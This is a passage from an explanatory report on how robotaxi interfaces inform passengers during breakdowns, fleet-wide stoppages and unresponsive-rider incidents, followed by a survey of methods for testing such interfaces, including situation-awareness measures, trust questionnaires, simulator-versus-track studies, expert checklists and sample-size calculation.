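The lever matters most when the power fails, because the touchscreen's door buttons then stop working. In that case, Tesla advises passengers to turn their heads away as they pull the lever, since a fully closed window may shatter, and warns that the doors might be heavy.

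Other operators put emergency controls overhead. Zoox's vehicles have an emergency call button above each row of seats, according to its *Rider Manual* (2025). MOIA, a Volkswagen company, has a support button with a phone icon above the seat and a red SOS/Stop button beside it, both connected to the same control centre (*In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*). MOIA's instructions apply to test rides that still have a safety driver, who can also help.

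Remote staff at Zoox (2025) can also play recorded messages to passengers. One explains how to use the emergency door release by breaking the glass, then pulling the handle and the door at the same time. A recording is clear and the same every time, but it can't answer questions.

In 2024, Waymo advised riders who felt unsafe to call 911, the US emergency number, and said the car might stay where it was until the police arrived. A rider with a stranger banging on the window might well want the car to drive on, and would at least need to be told why it wasn't moving.

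Messages can also contradict each other. Futurism's *Pump the Brakes* describes a group of women whose Waymo stopped on a highway and would not move. The screen displayed "please exit now" while a voice announced "vehicle approaching" each time a car passed. A support agent told them there was no way "to just physically move the cars". Waymo responded that riders can always get out by pulling the handle twice, but that was not the help the women wanted while traffic was passing.

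A prompt to get out at the end of a trip and a warning about opening the door into traffic probably each made sense to their writers, but they conflict when a car is approaching. Software that detects the car could withhold the prompt. A single program that decides which safety message goes first would prevent such clashes. The support agent should see the same screen as the passenger.

### Riders who don't answer

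All these controls and messages depend on the passenger being awake. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute ride one night in 2025. A remote agent tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers and finally called 911. Firefighters in Los Angeles opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

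Emergency crews in Austin call unresponsive riders "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Without the number of rides, that count doesn't show how common the problem is per trip, but the calls do occupy ambulances and fire engines. Carlson and Lung write that agents try to reach the rider through the speakers and look through the cabin cameras, and that company protocols often require a 911 call if the rider still does not respond.

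A robotaxi has no driver to shake a sleeping passenger awake, but it could vibrate the seat, turn on bright cabin lights and sound an alarm on the rider's phone, starting shortly before arrival. This would probably wake many sleepers before an agent got involved, though it needs testing.

Remotely checking on an unresponsive passenger should not delay the emergency call for long, because an agent using a speaker and a camera can't reliably distinguish sleep from a stroke or an overdose. First responders have to assume the worst. Kasendar was fine, but an hour's wait could have been dangerous for a passenger who had collapsed.

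### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. In at least 63 cases people had to retrieve the cars by hand, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

The cars could cross dark junctions, and did so more than 7,000 times that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm the decision first, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, Waymo said in a statement reproduced in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Some robotaxis then blocked others, according to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre at the university's law school. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo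 eventually instructed the fleet to pull over and park, and promised an update to let the cars cross such junctions more decisively.

The wait for remote help grows quickly when many cars request it at once. Suppose one assistant covers 40 cars and each question takes a minute. On an ordinary day, two cars seldom request help at the same time, so hardly anybody waits. If all 40 do, the last one gets its answer after 40 minutes, even though nothing is wrong with the car. An estimate based on ordinary days would be only a minute or two. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many cars it has for each remote operator, so nobody outside the company can calculate the wait with real figures.

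Little is known about what the screens showed riders on the evening of the San Francisco power outage. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars froze in the middle of rides. SFCTA's account of the March 2026 hearing covers blocked streets, slow answers on the first-responder hotline and the removal of cars, but not passengers' experience inside them.

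Much more is known about the failure in Wuhan three months later. The malfunction message on one rider's screen gave the cause, who would help and how long the wait would be. By the standard of the DLR experiment, in which stating the expected wait improved people's understanding, it was a good message. But the estimate was wrong. The message promised staff within five minutes, and they had not arrived when the rider pressed the SOS button.

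Lu, stuck on the elevated ring road, waited far longer for an explanation. About 30 minutes after his car stopped, an automated voice gave a "network issue" as the reason, Jiemian News reported. He couldn't get through on the SOS system while the car was in the middle of the road, City News Service reported, and the car left the main carriageway only after the system responded. He could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the traffic, and other riders were also afraid to get out, according to AP. Staying inside was not safe either, as some videos showed stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

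Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. If he is right, the same failure could have stopped the cars and cut passengers off from the people who were supposed to explain why.

A car therefore needs some messages that it can play without a connection. These could tell passengers that the car has lost contact with its operator, repeat the advice on seat belts and doors, and give a number to call from their own phones. They should not give an arrival time for help, because a car without a connection can't confirm that anyone has set off.

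Large stoppages have continued in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco reported in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars could not get through flooded streets. Fireworks are scheduled and storms are forecast, so an operator could warn riders about them at booking, when they can still choose another way home.

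### What the rules require

Germany has the most direct rule. According to DLR, the country's ordinance on autonomous vehicles, the AFGBV, requires a vehicle to stop and wait for remote support when it meets a problem it can't resolve. Since a 2021 amendment, the Road Traffic Act has also required the vehicle's technical supervisor, who oversees it remotely, to contact the occupants immediately when the vehicle enters its minimal risk state. Passengers are therefore entitled to hear from a person, though the supervisor may not know how long the wait will be.

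So far, the UN rules provide less for robotaxi passengers. Regulation 157 sets out a detailed sequence of warnings, but for vehicles with a driver who can take the wheel. Draft Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems more broadly, but in December 2026 it was still open to objections.

In the United States, state authorities do much of the regulating. California requires the operator of a driverless passenger service to have a Passenger Safety Plan, and to submit a new version for approval when a change in its operations materially affects the plan. In January, Waymo requested approval of such an update, which covered the Ojai van. The Ojai was open to all riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles by August, which suggests that the regulator approved the update.

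Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in 2026 after the vehicles blocked first responders. The new rules require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). They are mainly a response to problems outside the car. Federal safety standards also apply, but Zoox's 2025 manual describes its robotaxi as a demonstration vehicle exempt from some of them.

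Plans like California's leave the design of the interface largely to the company. Waymo's update includes a prompt on the in-car screen that lets riders mark their need for support as urgent, which would have been useful in Wuhan. When hundreds of cars are waiting for the same few agents, the prompt could put a passenger stopped in a motorway lane ahead of one parked at the kerb, if the connection still works.

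## Testing whether an interface does its job

A company that decides what passengers see during an unplanned stop also has to find out whether the messages work. Riders can like a screen without learning anything useful from it, so asking whether they liked it is not enough. An interface is less likely to pass a test by chance if the designer settles five things before anyone sees it: the claim being tested, the measure, the setting, the number of participants and the pass mark.

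Suppose the interface is a new message for robotaxis that stop on a fast road. A good claim to test is that passengers will know they should stay in the car and that somebody is coming. "The message reassures passengers" is a weaker claim, because a false message could reassure them too. A minute after the stop, a researcher could ask each passenger what she would do now and whether anyone is on the way. The answers could show that the claim is false, which a rating of the message's clarity could not do, since someone who has misread the message may find it perfectly clear.

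The test has to make it possible for passengers to miss the message, so they need a phone in their hand and a ride long enough to get bored. The team should set the pass mark, such as 57 correct answers out of 60, before seeing the results. Otherwise 50 out of 60 may seem good enough, although it would leave one passenger in six likely to make a mistake beside fast traffic.

### What the instruments measure and miss

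The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know about a scene, not how well informed they feel. Researchers stop a simulated ride, blank the screens and ask questions with right and wrong answers. For a fallback driver, these might test perception (is there a vehicle to her left?), understanding (why is her car slowing?) and anticipation (is the van ahead about to change lane?). *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains that the method detects differences better when the pauses come at random times than when researchers ask the questions at the end.

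*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. It recommends SAGAT as the best current practice because SAGAT has the most extensive evidence of validity, but it also reports concerns about SAGAT's usability. Its pauses interrupt the ride, and people who expect more questions may watch the road more carefully than they normally would. Researchers also can't pause real traffic. A related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, avoids the pauses by asking questions while the activity continues.

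The questions also have to suit the person's role. Passengers need to know why the car has been standing still for five minutes, but not what is in the next lane. Self-ratings, which the Ulm experiments used, take less effort than SAGAT but can rise when a display makes people feel informed without informing them.

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire consists of 19 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Its scales cover the system's competence and reliability, how understandable and predictable it is, its developers' intentions, and overall trust. Two more scales measure people's general readiness to trust automation and their familiarity with similar systems. Researchers lose information if they report only one average. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, for example, a medical system scored 3.62 for performance and 4.40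 for its developers' intentions.

A 19-statement trust questionnaire is too long to repeat during a drive. Ebinger and colleagues instead asked a single question over the simulator's intercom eight times per drive to track trust as it fell and recovered. But a single question can't show which belief about the car changed, and neither method shows whether the trust is justified.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they did. In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs to weight them, but many researchers average the ratings or use the mental-demand scale alone. A low score is ambiguous, because a driver who took over easily and one who did not notice that the car had braked for her may both report little effort.

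The short User Experience Questionnaire is quicker still. People rate a product from −3 to +3 on eight pairs of opposites, such as "confusing" and "clear". Four pairs concern practical quality and four concern whether the product is interesting or novel. The main drawback is that people may rate the experience of automated driving instead of the display. Albers (2024) met this problem with the full 26-pair version in her Munich dissertation, *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*. She compared two interfaces for a Level 3 car, one of which followed design guidelines much more closely. Only one of the questionnaire's six scales, dependability, clearly separated them. Some participants were so excited about automated driving that they commented on the technology when asked about the display.

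Eye tracking can show whether a passenger looked at a message, but not whether she understood it. Moens and colleagues note that researchers have used it mainly to measure perception, the first level of situation awareness. Longer looks can also be a sign of a poor design. In Albers' experiments, people with the poorer design looked at the instrument display more after their first takeover request, perhaps because they were trying to find out what to do.

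Behaviour can reveal mistakes that people don't know they have made. Some of Albers' participants switched on the wrong driving mode without noticing, so their ratings could not reflect the error. For robotaxis, an operator could count pull-over requests, repeat bookings and calls asking why the car has stopped. But repeat bookings also depend on price and waiting time, and fewer calls might mean either a clearer message or a call button that is harder to find. The operator could separate these causes by installing the new interface in randomly selected cars.

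### From still images to a working service

More realistic settings generally give researchers less control. The table starts with the most controlled.

| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | Whether people understand a message once they are looking at it | Whether they would notice it, and what they would do |
| Online video | Differences between many versions, with hundreds of people | Motion, physical risk and the real cabin |
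| Driving simulator | Responses to dangerous events, repeated exactly | Real danger and, in most simulators, realistic motion |
| Closed track | Responses to real braking and staged hazards | Ordinary traffic and everyday reasons for travelling |
| Hidden human driver on a public road | Behaviour on a real journey that seems automated | Faults too dangerous to stage, and the software's own driving style |
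| Deployed service | What paying passengers do over months | Control over events, and often the cause of a change |

Researchers have found several ways to hide a driver so that a car seems to drive itself. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* describes a people carrier with a large screen concealing the driver, and a system that gave participants a disconnected steering wheel. These methods are especially useful for studies with blind passengers because most simulators rely on vision and reproduce sound, movement and smell poorly. But a hidden driver still drives like a person, so researchers who want to learn how passengers react to a robotaxi's unexplained stops have to get the driver to imitate them.

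Some newer methods combine real and simulated settings. In *Portobello* (2024), participants did the same study in a laboratory simulator and in a moving car. In the car, they wore a headset that showed the real street with virtual pedestrians added and a black divider hiding the driver. The car made the experience more realistic, but participants knew the automation was simulated because the researchers had told them a person was driving. *MRDrive* (Ebel, Getselev and colleagues, 2026) put people in a real vehicle cabin surrounded by a virtual road. This let them touch real controls, which is difficult in ordinary virtual reality. So far, the team has tried it only in a small pilot study.

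Albers' comparison is the most useful for interface designers because she ran nearly the same experiment twice, with 52 people in a stationary simulator and 61 others in a car on a test track. Each person used one of two interfaces in 12 situations and afterwards named the driving mode that had been active. People in the simulator averaged 11.54 correct answers with the better design and 11.38 with the poorer one, while those on the track averaged 11.33 and 10.14. The larger gap on the track was not statistically significant, but the experimenters' ratings of how well people managed showed the same pattern, and in those ratings it was significant. The ratings may have been biased, though, because the experimenters knew which design each person had.

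Albers concludes that a simulator usually identifies the better design but not the size of its advantage, and that problems found there will probably be worse on a track. People on the track made more mistakes than those in the simulator but tended to rate the interfaces higher, which Albers attributes to the excitement of riding in a real automated car. On one four-question usability scale, the poorer design scored 68 out of 100 in the simulator and 78 on the track. A company that relied on ratings from its track test could therefore judge the poorer design good enough to launch.

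Other comparisons show that how well a simulator matches a real car depends on what researchers measure. Albers reports that Poisson and others found no difference in reaction times to takeover requests between a simulator and a hidden-driver car on a track. But people in the real car broke off their other activities more often, so a simulator may exaggerate how absorbed drivers become. Bellem and others found that comfort in a moving simulator matched comfort in a real car for only one of two simulator settings. Albers also cites a review in which more than a third of studies comparing driving speed found that simulators reproduced neither the size nor the direction of the effects seen in real cars.

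Researchers could use still images to settle the wording of the stop message, then use a simulator or a car with a hidden driver to test whether people notice it, and finally try it in a few working automated cars. Each step costs more than the last, so it makes sense to remove obvious faults early.

### Checking a display against a list

Experts can find many of those faults without recruiting participants. *Test procedure for evaluating the human–machine interface of vehicles with automated driving* (Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) proposes three steps: listing every state and change of mode the system can have, having experts check the interface, and then testing it with users. The procedure checks whether the interface meets the minimum requirements of NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A driver must be able to tell whether the system is working properly, switched on, unavailable,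 faulty or asking her to take over. The procedure does not cover controllability, misuse or acceptance.

*Checklist for Expert Evaluation of HMIs of Automated Vehicles* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2020) sets out the 20 items for the second step. Two experts who don't know the car take turns driving it and instructing each other. Each separately records major, minor or no concerns for every item, or notes that the item needs measuring or does not apply. They then agree on a joint rating.

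Schömig and colleagues describe two Level 2 cars that 14 specialists rode in during a workshop in 2019, which makes it possible to try some items on real displays:

- **High-priority information should be close to the driver's expected line of sight.** The Tesla Model 3 showed the state of its Autopilot only on the left of the central touchscreen, which would be a concern. The Cadillac with Super Cruise used the instrument panel and a light bar on the steering wheel, so it would do better.
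- **The design should work for colour-blind people, avoiding red with green and showing each state in a second way.** The Cadillac's wheel light was green when the system was on and red when the driver had to take over. Flashing and text messages also marked the warning, so an evaluator might record a minor concern.
- **After a sensor failure, the display should show the consequences and what the person has to do.** The "sensor lost" message that worried one of Deng and He's robotaxi riders did neither, which would be a major concern.

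The specialists agreed that technicians should eventually measure features such as text size and contrast. They also considered adding an item to the checklist on animated street views like Tesla's, but Schömig and colleagues decided against it until there was evidence on whether such views help or distract drivers. A checklist also cannot predict whether people will trust a car or learn to use it easily.

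Another checklist, described in *Methoden für die Bewertung der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, has 14 requirements for partly automated cars, including what the manual explains. Its developers tested it in two studies on real roads and one in a simulator. Both checklists focus on people who may have to drive. A version for passengers would need different items, such as whether the display tells them to stay seated and whether it updates the waiting time.

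Official guidance covers what a car must show in much more detail than how to test whether people understand it. In *An overview of standards and evaluation criteria*, a review for the Dutch government, Souman, van Weperen and van Dam (2021) found that UN Regulation 157 was the most specific set of standards for drivers and automated cars, but that there were few criteria for evaluating how they interact. A tester can use a stopwatch to check that a takeover warning becomes stronger within four seconds, but not to check that the driver knows what it means. Draft Regulation 185 would require a documented safety case, with the carmaker providing much of the evidence.

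Existing distraction tests don't transfer easily to automated vehicles. Souman and colleagues report that looking away from the road for more than two seconds is linked to crashes, but a Level 3 driver may look away for far longer. Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles* that activities other than driving might help by preventing fatigue. TNO (2023), a Dutch research organisation, has started work on a questionnaire meant to suit different systems and users. In a first trial, 99 people used its 15 questions to rate six displays online.

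### How many people a test needs

Suppose a designer hopes that a new takeover signal will save half a second, or 18 metres at 130 km/h. Takeover times vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 second. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and wants an 80% chance of finding the half-second difference if it does. With a separate group for each signal, the number of people per group is

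*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *d* the difference she wants to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is 2 × 7.84 × 1 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group and 126 in total. To detect a difference of a quarter of a second, she would need four times as many.

Most experiments are much smaller. The studies of Level 3 interfaces that Albers reviewed tested 12 to 57 potential users each, and five of the seven recruited them from the researchers' own company. The Delft experiment on coloured lights had 15 people per group. With the same assumptions and one takeover each, groups of 15 would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a half-second difference, and could reliably detect only differences of about a second or more. Recording four takeovers per person helped, but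 less than recruiting four times as many drivers would have.

Small groups are more likely than large ones to differ from each other by chance before the test begins. El Jouhri and colleagues reduced this risk by asking people about their trust and experience beforehand and using the answers to balance the groups.

The study needs far fewer participants if each person tries both signals. About 32 people in total are enough when a person's two takeover times have a correlation of 0.5. But only the first takeover is a surprise, and practice, which sped up the Delft drivers, could hide the half-second effect unless half the participants start with each signal.

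Small samples are better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. Albers cites research suggesting that five people can reveal about 80% to 85% of the usability problems that a larger sample would find. Testing for a rare but dangerous failure takes far more people. If all 63 drivers in a group take over successfully, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%.

### Errors that flatter an interface

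Researchers who count any rise in trust as success will approve an interface that makes people trust a bad car. If they compare a more capable car with a less capable one, they should judge the interface by whether it widens the gap in trust between the two, not by whether it raises average trust.

Testing only a car that never fails causes a similar problem. Neither the Coventry pod's display nor the waiting time in DLR's online study could be wrong. A test of a stop message should include at least one ride on which help arrives late, because passengers will then learn whether the updates are useful. A test for fallback drivers should include a fault that the car does not announce, in a simulator where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

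Many studies also measure only the first contact. In *Scared to Trust?*, 47 people rated their trust after about five minutes of automated driving. That may be enough to study how personality affects early trust, as the study set out to do, but it is little evidence of a commuter's trust after six months. Albers argues that people should be able to use an interface without training, and recommends testing first contact only to check this. A second session some weeks later would show whether the novelty has worn off and whether people still remember what each signal means.

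Asking people to rate every version side by side makes small differences more noticeable and can reveal to them what the researchers hope to find. But Albers' participants, who each saw only one design, had nothing to compare it with and gave both designs high marks. She therefore considers side-by-side comparison better for measuring satisfaction and separate groups better for measuring how well people use an interface. Researchers can do both by having each person ride with one version and answer questions about it before seeing the others and ranking them. They should keep the two sets of answers apart, since a passenger in a stopped robotaxi sees only one screen.
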